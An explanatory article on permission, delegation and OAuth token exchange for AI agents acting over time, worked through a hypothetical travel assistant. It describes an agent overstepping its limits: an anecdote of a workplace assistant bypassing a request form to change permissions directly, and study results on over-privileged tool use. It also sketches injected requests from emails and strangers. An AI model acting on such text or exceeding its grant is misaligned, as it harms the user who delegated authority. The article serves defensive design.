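# Permission and delegation for autonomous software agents that act over time

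## The basic terms of permissions, grants and agents

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may use which resources, and how. It developed on machines that several people shared. In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) writes that the original aim was to keep one user's malice or error from harming the others, and that the reasons for protecting users from one another apply just as strongly to programs.

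An agent is a program that acts for someone and chooses at least some of its own actions. In most recent agents, a large language model takes in a request, picks a tool from a set, takes in the result and picks again. To be useful, such an agent needs authority over someone's mail, money or files. That person often grants more authority than they realise, and has often stopped watching by the time the agent uses it. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue that access control must give the agent enough authority for its task and keep it within the bounds of what the user delegated.

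### Ana's assistant

Suppose Ana has a conference to attend and lets an assistant arrange the trip over six weeks. The assistant may read and send her mail, write to her calendar and spend up to 900 euros on her card. It starts two more agents, one to book the flight and one to book the hotel. Ana answers a question now and then, but she is busy with other things for most of the six weeks.

A principal is any party to which a system attributes requests. Ana is a principal, and so are the assistant, the flight agent, the hotel agent and the companies that run her mail, calendar and card. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describe the principal as "the unit of accountability in a computer system".

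A permission is a rule that allows one kind of operation on one kind of resource, so reading mail and sending mail require separate permissions. A grant is all the authority that one principal gives another, together with its conditions. Ana's grant to the assistant includes four permissions, the spending limit of 900 euros and the purpose of the trip. An approval is a person's explicit consent to one action or to one expansion of a grant. If the only sensible flight and hotel together cost 950 euros, the assistant would need Ana's approval for the extra 50.

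### The access matrix

Lampson's way of writing permissions down is a table, the access matrix. Each row belongs to a principal (Lampson's own word is "domain"), each column to a resource, and the cell where they meet holds the rights of that principal over that resource. At the moment when Ana says yes, her matrix looks like this:

| Principal | Mailbox | Calendar | Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | owner, read, send | owner, read, write | owner, spend |
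| Assistant | read, send | write | spend up to 900 euros |
| Flight agent | none | none | none |
| Hotel agent | none | none | none |

In Lampson's design, the protection system interprets only one of these words, "owner". The program in charge of each resource looks up the cell and interprets the rest. The matrix can therefore hold the figure of 900 euros, but the card service has to add up the spending.

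Lampson also gave rules for changing the cells. The owner of a resource can write any right over it into any row. Another principal can copy a right it holds into someone else's row, but only if the right carries a mark he calls the copy flag. Without the flag, he explains, there would be no way to stop an undebugged subordinate program from giving access away. Suppose Ana sets the flag on the assistant's right to spend but not on its mail rights. The assistant can then fill in the flight and hotel agents' card cells but not their mailbox cells. In 1971 Lampson considered it unresolved whether an owner should also be able to remove a right from the table, though most systems of the day allowed it.

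Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so storing the whole table would waste space. An access control list stores one column and keeps it with the resource. The list for Ana's mailbox would have two entries, one for Ana and one for the assistant, and the mail service would look up whoever made the request. A system can instead store each row with its principal, as a set of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder compare it to a ticket, because whoever presents it has proved their right to the thing named on it, so the guard doesn't need a list.

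At any one moment, access control lists and capabilities hold the same information. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that they differ once the access matrix starts to change. An access control list refers to principals by name, and someone has to keep those names up to date. This is manageable for user accounts, which change slowly, but much harder for programs that start and stop all day, so in practice the lists name accounts. The running program itself holds a capability, however briefly it runs. The paper argues for capabilities, and its survey of existing systems is more than twenty years old, but the pattern it describes is familiar from ordinary laptops, where any program Ana starts runs under her account.

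### What a program can really do

Ambient authority is authority that a program can use merely by running under some identity, without presenting anything specific to the request. Miller and colleagues picture a world with doors but no keys, in which a door opens for anyone deemed worthy. On Unix, for example, a program asks to open a file by name, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under.

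Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, show the difference with two Unix commands that both copy one file into another. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two file names as text and has to open the files itself. Since the user might have typed any name, the program needs access to every file the user can reach. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat` already open. Those open files are all that `cat` needs, and they work much like capabilities. On a normal system, however, `cat` also runs with all of the user's authority, although this isn't visible in the command. Ambient authority also allows the confused deputy, a program that someone else manipulates into misusing its authority.

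A list of permissions can also mislead because programs communicate with each other. In Miller and Shapiro's example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text, so he can read it anyway. A program's effective authority is everything it can bring about, directly or through other programs, regardless of its permission list. In Ana's table, the flight agent's mailbox cell is empty. But if the agent can query the assistant, and the assistant answers using Ana's mail, the flight agent can in effect read her mail.

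Miller and Shapiro point out that the arrangement of permissions alone gives only an outer limit on effective authority. If no chain of permitted contacts leads from the flight agent to the mailbox, the agent cannot reach it. If a chain exists, the agent may be able to reach the mailbox, depending on how the programs along the chain behave. A programmer can work out how a small forwarding program behaves by reading its code. This is much harder for an assistant whose replies come from a language model, so it will often be impossible to say more than that the agent might reach the mailbox.

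### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder drew up eight design principles for protection, which they offered more as warnings than as absolute rules. Two of the principles come up often in work on agents.

Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error. If a privilege is misused, there are also fewer programs to investigate. Miller and Shapiro write that it is unclear whether the principle calls for the least permission or the least authority, and they consider the difference enormous. The flight agent, with its row of empty cells, has the least possible permission but may have far more authority than its job requires.

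Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to be suspicious of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because each remembered result must be updated whenever the authority changes. If Ana's mail provider checked the assistant's rights on the first day and relied on the result for six weeks, any change Ana made to those rights in the third week would have no effect.

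### How OAuth hands out authority

Before a standard existed, the simple way to let one online service use another was to give it the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this. The outside application has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets far more access than it needs, and the account owner cannot limit that access to part of the data or to a period of time. The owner also cannot cut off one application without cutting off all of them. A break-in at any one application exposes everything the password protects.

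OAuth replaces the shared password with separate credentials for each application. For Ana's mail the steps run as follows.

1. The assistant sends Ana's browser to her mail provider's authorization server, the machine that issues the credentials, with a list of the scopes it wants. A scope is a label, such as "read mail", that says what the holder of a token may do with it.
2. Ana signs in at her own provider and gets a consent screen, which names the assistant and the scopes. The assistant never receives her password.
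3. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the assistant with a code.
4. The assistant proves its own identity to the authorization server, hands in the code and receives an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope and a limited lifetime.
5. The assistant presents the access token with its requests for mail. The server that holds the mail checks the token and answers.
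6. When the access token expires, the mail server rejects it. The assistant then turns to its refresh token, a second credential that it received along with the first access token, and exchanges it at the authorization server for a new access token with the same or a narrower scope.

Hardt leaves refresh tokens optional. The assistant sends the access token with every request and the refresh token only to the authorization server, so it is sensible to keep the access token's life short. Ana plays no part in the renewal, so even if her provider issues access tokens that last an hour, one visit to the consent screen could authorize the assistant for all six weeks.

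Hardt's term "authorization grant" can cause confusion because it means only the credential that the application trades for its first token (here, the code). That credential is one part of Ana's grant in the wider sense, and it doesn't contain the purpose of the trip or the limit on her card.

The change from passwords to tokens also illustrates the difference between impersonation and delegation. With Ana's password, the assistant would be impersonating her, because it would act under her identity and the mail provider could not tell its requests from hers. Delegation means acting for another principal under one's own identity, so that both are visible. The provider issues the token to the assistant on Ana's authority, so it can keep track of both identities. Token exchange, in which a service trades one token for another, can carry both further down a chain.

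The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data sources. Zhou and Zhang note that its authorization specification relies on OAuth 2.1, a revision that is still unfinished. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt last updated their draft, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, on 2 September 2026, and their working group plans to submit it for review in December.

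### What an agent acting over time changes

All of this machinery predates agents, and most of it assumes that someone specified the program's behaviour in advance. In a conventional distributed system, as Zhou and Zhang observe, the code fixes which component calls which. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so when Ana states a goal, nobody knows on the first day which messages the assistant will read or which websites it will use. Two ways of reaching the same result can require very different authority. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to write a report from approved records. It can process the records locally, or it can retrieve a broader set and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the first plan does the job with less disclosure. Neither a finished report nor a booked trip would therefore establish that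 the agent stayed within its authority.

The text an agent reads while it works also influences what it does. An email from the conference organisers can contain the name of the nearest hotel and a request for a copy of Ana's passport. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the evidence a source supplies from the authority it holds. The organisers may well be right about the hotel, but they cannot extend Ana's grant. The problem is that the language model receives both the hotel name and the request as the same kind of text.

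An agent can also delegate work to other agents, which may together exceed a limit that each of them obeys. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the agent delegates to two purchasing agents with permission to buy one item each. Both obey their limits, but the user ends up with two items. Similarly, if Ana's assistant gives its full 900-euro ceiling to both the flight agent and the hotel agent, they can spend 1,800 euros in total without either breaking a rule.

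Ana is also absent when the assistant acts. Scheduled programs have always run without their owners present, but they repeated steps that someone had chosen beforehand. The assistant makes new decisions in the fifth week based on a consent screen from the first. By then a colleague may have taken over her talk, or her department may have cut its travel budget. Her token will still pass its check, because the check covers the token's scope and lifetime, not whether Ana still wants the trip.

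Finally, an agent's actions can take effect after it has stopped. The assistant may have left a message in a queue, or sent a booking request that the hotel has yet to process. Withdrawing the assistant's credential does not by itself cancel a request that another company already holds, and no change of permissions can recall information that a recipient has already read. Ana could switch the assistant off on a Tuesday and find a new charge on her card on Thursday. A payment request that timed out just before she switched it off is harder to handle, because the lack of a reply does not show whether the payment succeeded. Zhou and Zhang advise asking the service what happened to the request and, until it answers, treating the purchase as one that may already have gone through.

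## How software bundles authority out of sight

The access matrix leaves out facts that help determine what Ana's assistant can bring about, such as the account it runs under, the number of operations each scope covers, the credentials on the same machine, and the websites that accept a message to Ana's mailbox as proof of her identity. Most of these arrangements are older than agents, and developers had practical reasons for them.

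### Whole accounts and broad scopes

Suppose Ana installs the assistant on her laptop. It runs under her local account and can open her tax returns as easily as the conference programme. No consent screen lists these files, because starting the program gives it access to them. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common way to deploy agents that write code or prepare documents. It is quick and convenient, but the agent can impersonate the user, and the organisation loses non-repudiation, the ability to establish who carried out an action. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, to limit them to part of the machine.

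People also give agents their passwords. NIST calls this common too, and warns that companies may struggle to tell such an agent from a human customer. With Ana's mail password, the assistant could change her recovery phone number and lock her out, which a token for reading and sending mail would not normally allow. The NIST post draws on public comments and conversations with people in the industry, and gives no figures for how often either practice occurs.

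The tools an agent loads can inherit an account in the same way. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, write that any MCP plugin can inherit broad system privileges with little isolation or oversight. They analysed the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found functions for network access in 1,438 and for system resources in 1,237. Many of the applications will have needed these functions, so the counts show how widely the code uses this authority but give little indication of how much of it was excessive.

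OAuth tokens are meant to give access to less than a whole account, but the provider decides how narrow each scope is. Ana wants the assistant to read messages about one trip. If her provider offers a single scope for reading mail, the assistant gets every message in the mailbox, including fifteen years of private correspondence. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists similar cases: tools for summarising email that can also delete and send it, and a tool for the sales database Salesforce that can retrieve any record when its job involves only one type. An agent that loads several tools also has all their rights combined. If one tool can read mail and another can post to any website, the agent can publish Ana's mail, although neither tool's permission list mentions publishing mail.

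Browser extensions are an older example of one permission with a wide reach. When Ana submits a login form, her browser puts the password into a web request, and an extension with the right permission can read the request before it leaves. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) reports on 101,414 extensions collected from the Chrome store in August and September 2022. Of these, 4,169 (about 4%) could read the body of any web request, and 19 of those had at least 500,000 users each. The permission let these extensions read passwords, though most may never have done so.

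### Roles that collect rights

A program on a server usually acts under a service account, which belongs to the program rather than to a person, or under a role, a named set of permissions that a cloud provider attaches to the program while it runs. A developer writes the permissions into a policy, and nobody sees a consent screen. A missing permission breaks the program at once, but an unneeded one causes no visible trouble.

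*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) describes how such policies become too broad on Amazon's cloud platform, AWS. Developers save time by using wildcards such as `s3:*`, which allows every operation on Amazon's storage service, from reading a file to deleting the whole store. They also write one policy for a whole application. In one task-management application, five small functions shared a policy with six permissions, although each needed only one, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them. Giving each function only what it needed would have cut the total from 30 permissions to 5.

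A role can also gain permissions when its owner does nothing. Cloud providers maintain ready-made "managed" policies and can change them. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that in December 2021, AWS mistakenly added the right to read stored objects to a managed policy intended to provide only metadata about those objects. Developers also cause permissions to accumulate. According to *MCP-38*, new features of an MCP server request additional scopes, and nobody removes the scopes when the features disappear. NIST calls this kind of accumulation "entitlements creep".

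Service accounts also hide who asked for an action. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by the product leader Vivek Vuppala, describes a test of a workplace assistant whose job was to file requests for access. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly. Vuppala warns that an agent with a shared administrator account would succeed, and the log would contain the service account's name but nothing about the employee who had asked. This is one person's anecdote, but it suggests that a helpful agent with a powerful account can cause this problem without any attack.

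### Credentials in readable files

Many services accept an API key, a long string that a program sends with each request. The key typically covers the whole service and works for anyone who has a copy. NIST writes that developers often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. An agent with permission to read a folder can therefore use any unprotected key inside it. If a settings file on Ana's laptop contains a key for her company's travel account, an assistant with access to her files can book travel at the company's expense, regardless of any limit she has put on her own card.

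Some add-ons for agents look for such files. An agent skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a particular task. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) identified 52 skills with code that accessed stored credentials, such as login tokens, the keys for remote servers, or password managers. One script read a Google token from a file in the user's home directory. This may have been legitimate, since a skill that works with someone's Google account needs a token. But any other program running under the same user account on the computer can usually open the same file.

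### The confused deputy

A trusted tool can also act with broader rights than its user has. Suppose Ana's employer runs an expenses tool whose service account can open every employee's claims, and the assistant asks for a claim by its number. If the tool checks only its own account's permissions, the assistant will receive a colleague's claim if it enters that claim's number by mistake. The tool is then a "confused deputy", a term from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what Hardy calls "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

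1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file for optional debugging output.
2. The staff also had the compiler collect statistics in a file named (SYSX)STAT. To make this possible, they gave it "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL.
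4. A user came to know this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output.
5. The compiler passed the name on and asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had the licence and agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy points out that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff added the licence for a different purpose. He considers several checks the compiler might have made and finds fault with each. It could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. A special rule for the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed.

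The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and it had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. If the compiler had tried to open the billing file on the user's authority alone, the operating system would have refused. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy counted fourteen "and"s and "or"s in the rule for when a program could open a file.

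With capabilities, the compiler doesn't need the licence. It holds one capability for the statistics file and uses it whenever it writes statistics. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. The user in the story had no capability for the billing file, so he could not have passed one, and knowing the file's name would not have helped. The compiler doesn't have to decide whose authority to use, because each capability includes the authority to use its file. Similarly, the expenses tool could require the assistant to present a capability for Ana's claim instead of a number.

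This protection has a limit that matters a great deal for agents. A capability specifies what its holder can do with a resource, but not when the holder should do it. Suppose Ana gives her assistant a capability for the scan of her passport, because the airline needs it, and the assistant can also send mail. A stranger writes to the assistant, claims to work for the airline and asks for the scan. If the assistant sends it, every check succeeds, because the assistant is using only rights it properly holds. Hardy's compiler would use its capability for the statistics file only to write statistics, because its programmers had written the code that way. In Ana's assistant, a language model determines what to use each capability for, and the stranger's message is part of its input.

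An agent may also use too much authority without an adversary's influence. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models in three domains, with no adversary in any test case. Each model first had to pick a skill from a large library with many overlapping skills, ideally the one with just enough privilege for the task. It then had to carry out the skill without using broader tools than the skill allowed. The models often failed at both stages, and over-privileged behaviour occurred more often than not. Smaller sets of capabilities would limit the damage. Asking the user each time would too, but NIST warns that frequent requests lead to consent fatigue.

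### Ana's mailbox as a route to other accounts

Many websites let people reset a forgotten password through a link sent to their email address. *Web password recovery* (2018) cites a study by Bonneau and colleagues in which 92% of 138 websites used email for password recovery. Ana's permission to read mail can therefore give access to accounts that her access matrix does not list.

An account access graph sets out these connections. Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022), in *I’m Surprised So Much Is Connected*, use one dot for each account, device and credential, and arrows between them for access. Where access requires several things together, such as a password and a phone, the arrows have the same colour. Arrows of different colours stand for alternatives. In table form, part of Ana's graph might look like this:

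| Account | Usual way in | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | airline password | link sent to Ana's mailbox |
| Hotel website | hotel password | link sent to Ana's mailbox |
| Old mailbox | old mailbox password | link sent to Ana's mailbox |
| Photo store | photo store password | link sent to the old mailbox |
| Bank | bank password and code on phone | link sent to Ana's mailbox and code on phone |

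The assistant starts with access to Ana's mailbox and, we assume, can open web pages. In the first round, it can request reset links for the airline, the hotel website and the old mailbox, and use them to set new passwords. In the second round, it can use the old mailbox to get into the photo store. A third round gives it no further access. The bank stays out of reach because both ways in require the phone.

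The same calculation works for any graph of this kind. Let A₀ be what a program can use at the start. Each later set, Aₙ₊₁, contains everything in Aₙ plus every account, device or credential with at least one access route that requires only members of Aₙ. The calculation stops when a round adds nothing, and it always ends because every earlier round adds at least one member. The final set is everything reachable from A₀, and the program's effective authority consists of every operation that the members of this set allow.

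For Ana, the result undermines the limit of 900 euros. If the airline has her card details on file, the assistant could reset her airline password, sign in as Ana and buy a ticket with the stored card. The limit applies to the assistant's own right to spend, but the airline would charge the card as if Ana had made the purchase. A longer airline password would not prevent this. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security* (2024) scores accounts on this principle. An account gets the score of its weakest way in when there are several alternatives, and the score of the strongest requirement when access requires several things together.

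The graph also needs an arrow from the flight agent to the assistant's mail, because the assistant might pass on a reset link when the flight agent questions it. Reachability gives an outer limit, like the chains of contact described earlier, so an assistant that never requests a reset link has the same effective authority as one that does. Ana may want to treat the two differently, but she needs to know the outer limit when she considers what could go wrong.

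What the assistant can reach depends heavily on the starting set, A₀. If the assistant runs under Ana's account on her laptop, A₀ includes the websites where her browser is already signed in. If the laptop also displays her text messages, A₀ includes the codes sent to her phone, and the assistant can then reach her bank.

Hammann and colleagues interviewed 20 people in early 2020 and drew a graph for each of them. The graphs had 30 to 59 dots, but complete graphs would probably have had more, because the interviewers didn't try to list every account. They calculated which dot contributed most to access across the whole graph, and in 14 of the 20 it was a device, most often a phone. This is plausible, since a phone or laptop typically has an open mail session along with much else. It suggests that an agent on someone's own machine may start with more access than one with a mail token. The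 participants were young (25.5 on average) and described their accounts themselves, so the numbers may not apply to other people. A review of research on web authentication, *SoK* (2024), also concludes that users underestimate how far their accounts depend on each other.

The graph changes over the six weeks of Ana's project. If she opens an account on the conference website in week two and registers her usual address, the assistant's effective authority grows, even though nobody has changed its permissions. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs*, by Arnaboldi and colleagues, extends the method to cover users or attackers adding and removing accounts and credentials over time.

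### Whether a right can leak

Ana's graph was easy to work out because the accounts and the ways into them did not change during the calculation. In a running system, programs create other programs and pass rights to them. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether it is possible to predict where a right could end up.

Their model consists of an access matrix and a finite list of commands for changing it. A command first checks that certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out simple steps, each of which enters a right into a cell, deletes a right, or creates or destroys a principal or a resource. Lampson's rule that owners can hand out rights could be written as such a command. A command leaks a right if it enters the right into a cell that did not already contain it. The matrix is safe for a particular right if no sequence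 of commands can leak that right.

Leaks in this sense are often harmless, because any useful system lets owners share things. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend removing the owner and any other trusted principals from the matrix before asking whether the others could pass the right on. They count a leak even when the same command immediately deletes the right, since a program could copy the data in the meantime.

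Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system of this kind. Their proof uses the access matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each principal stands for one cell of the tape, and ownership links put the cells in order. The rights that a principal has over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is at that cell, the machine's state. The commands reproduce each of the machine's moves, creating a new principal whenever the machine needs more tape. A particular right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state, and mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict this for all machines. By simulating a universal Turing machine, which can run any other, they also obtained a single fixed set of commands for which safety is undecidable.

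Restrictions make the question decidable, though not always easy. If no command can create anything, an algorithm exists, but it probably needs exponential time, which would make it too slow for large systems. An algorithm also exists for systems in which each command takes only one simple step, but Harrison and colleagues considered these too limited to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the original paper's classification of how hard this one-step case is. The general undecidability result has a separate proof.

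The take-grant model, from the same period, has a much more encouraging result. It allows only a few fixed ways to pass on rights. A principal with a "take" right over another can take any right the other has, and a principal with a "grant" right over another can give the other any right it has itself. Principals can also create new principals and resources and give up rights. In 1977 Lipton and Snyder published an algorithm that decides whether one principal can obtain another's right. Its running time is proportional to the size of the graph of principals, resources and rights.

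In the simplest version, where every principal can act, a right can pass from one principal to another whenever a chain of take and grant links connects them, whichever way the links point. Suppose the assistant can take rights from the flight agent. The assistant's right to read mail can still pass to the flight agent. The flight agent creates a new object, over which it has both take and grant rights. The assistant takes the grant right over this object from the flight agent and uses it to give the object the right to read mail. The flight agent then takes that right from the object. This requires the assistant's cooperation, and the model tests the worst case by assuming that everyone cooperates.

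The undecidability result rules out a general tool that could accept any set of permission rules and always give a correct verdict. Harrison and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't rule out a proof for a particular system. The take-grant result shows the benefit of keeping the rules simple. If a platform let agents pass on rights in only a few fixed ways, it could check, before Ana approved a new agent, whether that agent could ever obtain her mail right. Neither result covers everything agents do, because both only follow rights through a matrix or graph. An assistant that summarises a private message for the flight agent may leave that matrix or graph unchanged.

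### How much excess authority researchers have measured

Researchers usually measure over-privilege by comparing the permissions a program has with those its code needs. Felt and colleagues did this for Android apps in 2011, and Fernandes and colleagues studied apps for SmartThings, a smart-home platform, in 2016.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta applied the same idea to 789 applications on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small functions on demand. The applications came from public code repositories and contained 1,293 functions. A program called PrivLess found the calls to Amazon's services in the source code, used Amazon's documentation to identify the permission each call required, and compared those permissions with the application's policy. It found excess permissions in 376 applications (47.7%). The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1. In 699 applications, all functions shared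 one policy. Seven allowed every operation on every resource in the account. Twelve had unneeded permissions that an attacker could use to hide their activity, for example by switching off logging.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested the results by trying to run five of the applications with the reduced policies. One would not deploy, and various functions in the others failed for unrelated reasons. They traced only one failure to a missing permission, which PrivLess had overlooked because the call went through third-party code. Such mistakes make a program appear to need fewer permissions than it does, so the study may overstate the excess somewhat. Commercial applications with private code may also differ from those that developers publish.

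Excess authority is harder to identify in agent skills because what a skill needs depends on what the user has asked for. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a skill that records working sessions and charts them. If a user asked only to see the past week's chart, the skill would also send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram, along with details of the user's computer and command history. Sending a report might be right if the user had asked for it. Wu and colleagues therefore call an action over-privileged if the user's request does not cover it, or if the agent can complete the task just as well without it.

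Researchers collected 110,046 agent skills from public marketplaces and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unavailable packages. Their analysis program, SkillScope, looked for actions that didn't fit a skill's stated purpose. It then generated user requests, ran the skill on them with and without the suspicious action, and used a language model to compare the two runs. It confirmed over-privileged behaviour in 6,590 skills, just under 10%. In 5,092 of these, the behaviour came only from the written instructions, not from any script, so a scanner that examined only the code would have missed it.

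A language model made the final judgement, so its accuracy matters. In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 that were over-privileged and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. Wu and colleagues also checked 300 of the skills it had flagged in the large collection and estimated that about 94% of its findings there were correct. The cloud study counted permissions that a program had but did not need, even if it never used them, while SkillScope counted actions that skills performed in tests. The 10% figure therefore does not mean that skills are safer than cloud functions.

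Two studies examined whether MCP servers require any credential from callers. One of them, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), covered 7,973 live servers. It found that 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools to anyone, 2,312 (29%) relied on fixed tokens or API keys, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. Some of the open servers may provide only public information, but the study found that others can expose sensitive data.

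*Exposed by Design* (2026) found even less use of OAuth, with 380 of 414 audited servers lacking it. The two samples differ, so the numbers do not establish a trend. In some deployments the fixed token was predictable or even empty, so it was worthless as a check. Across a larger group of 640 servers, the study counted 687 tools that required no credential and, judging by their names and descriptions, could run operating-system commands. Anyone who could reach such a tool over the network would have the same authority on that machine as the server's account, without the owner having granted it.

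## Recording who acts for whom

In the fourth week, Ana learns that someone has withdrawn her from a conference panel by email. The message came from her own address. She may have written it and forgotten, a thief may have her password, or the assistant may have sent it. Whether she can find out depends on what her mail provider's log contains. If the assistant signs in as Ana, the log line looks like this:

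`14:02 send user=ana to=panels@conference.example`

If the assistant has its own identity and acts on her authority, the line can include both names:

`14:02 send user=ana actor=assistant to=panels@conference.example`

Impersonation produces the first line, which would look the same under all three explanations. The second line, produced by delegation, points to the assistant or to someone who has stolen the assistant's credentials.

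Separate identities are useful in a log only if they reach the service. Some companies route their agents' requests through a proxy, which attaches the credentials so that the agents never hold them. In Help Net Security's interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of KloudStax warns that if the proxy uses one shared credential, every agent looks identical in the logs.

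### Speaking for someone and quoting them

A service that receives a request from the assistant has to work out whose request it is. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, developed a logic for this. One of the co-authors is Lampson, who introduced the access matrix. The logic has three basic expressions:

- "A says s" means that principal A makes the statement s, which can be a command.
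- "A controls s" means that the service trusts A on s. If A says s, the service accepts s. Each entry in an access control list is a statement of this form.
- "A ⇒ B", or "A speaks for B", means that A is at least as powerful as B. Whenever A says something, the service can conclude that B says it too.

Let A be Ana, B the assistant and r the request "send this mail". If Ana delegates all her powers, the mail server can derive the following.

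1. Ana signs a statement that the assistant speaks for her: A says (B ⇒ A).
2. The server trusts Ana on who speaks for her: A controls (B ⇒ A). It therefore accepts B ⇒ A.
3. The assistant makes the request: B says r. Because B ⇒ A, it follows that A says r.
4. Ana is on the access list for her mailbox: A controls r. The server accepts r and sends the mail.

From the third step on, the request counts as Ana's own. The server needs no entry for the assistant, which can do anything she can. Abadi and colleagues wanted a form of delegation that lets a service base its decisions on both identities. A file server, for example, might stop a workstation known to be malicious from reading a user's files, even if the user has logged on to it.

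They therefore distinguish between quoting a principal and acting for one. "B quoting A", written B|A, says r whenever B says that A says r. Quoting requires no consent from A, so a stranger who writes "Ana has asked me to collect her passport scan" is quoting Ana even if she doesn't know him. Acting for A, written "B for A", also requires that A has delegated to B.

Abadi and colleagues define "B for A" by imagining a delegation server, D, which confirms the claims of genuine delegates. "B for A" is shorthand for (B ∧ D)|A, which means that B and D both quote A. Ana (A) delegates to the assistant (B) by stating that B|A ⇒ D|A, which means that D quotes her as saying anything the assistant quotes her as saying. When the assistant says that Ana says r, the mail server can conclude that D says the same, and therefore that "B for A" says r. D doesn't have to exist, and they remark that it may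 be better if it doesn't, because then nobody can attack it.

The mail server's access list can have a separate entry for "the assistant for Ana", with the right to send mail but not to delete it. A request in which the assistant merely quotes Ana will not satisfy this entry, which requires delegation. A properly delegated request will also satisfy an entry for the assistant quoting Ana, since it comes with stronger evidence.

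### Exchanging one token for another

On the web, a program can obtain a token that identifies both parties through a protocol that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define. Engineers often refer to this standard by its number, RFC 8693. The program sends one or two tokens to an authorization server and asks for a new one. The main fields of the request are:

| Field | Contents in Ana's case |
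|---|---|
| `subject_token` (required) | a token that identifies Ana, on whose behalf the program makes the request |
| `actor_token` (optional) | a token that identifies the assistant, which will do the acting |
| `audience` or `resource` (optional) | the service where the assistant will use the new token |
| `scope` (optional) | the permissions the assistant wants |

The response contains the new token, its type and usually its lifetime in seconds. It must also include the scope if this differs from what the program requested. The server typically does not add a refresh token, but the standard allows one when the program needs access after the user has left.

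In the standard's worked examples, requests for delegation include an actor token and requests for impersonation do not. If the assistant sends only Ana's token, the new token identifies Ana and contains nothing about the assistant. If the assistant also sends its own actor token, the server may issue a token that identifies both, depending on its policy.

The new token is often a JSON Web Token, a common format made up of labelled statements called claims. The `sub` claim identifies the subject, Ana, and the `act` claim identifies the current actor. A third claim, `may_act`, goes into a token before any exchange and identifies a party eligible to become the actor. If Ana's original token contains `may_act` with the assistant's name, the authorization server can compare that name with the actor token and reject any other program. Because `may_act` can hold only identity details, an expiry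 date inside it would have no meaning, and Ana cannot use it to let the assistant act for her until Friday.

A request that lists several scopes and several services covers every scope at every service. Suppose Ana's mail and calendar services both name their scopes "read" and "write", and the assistant needs to read mail and write to the calendar. One token with both scopes for both services would also let it write to the mailbox and read the calendar. A separate token for each service would avoid this.

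The authorization server should also check which program is requesting a token. Jones and colleagues leave this check to each deployment, but they note that without it, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

Now suppose the assistant asks the flight agent to book a seat, and sends its own token along with the call. The flight agent presents that token to the authorization server as the subject token, with its own token as the actor token. It receives a token for the booking service with these claims:

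```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example",
  "aud": "https://booking.example",
  "exp": 1793000000,
  "scope": "flights.book",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "flight-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

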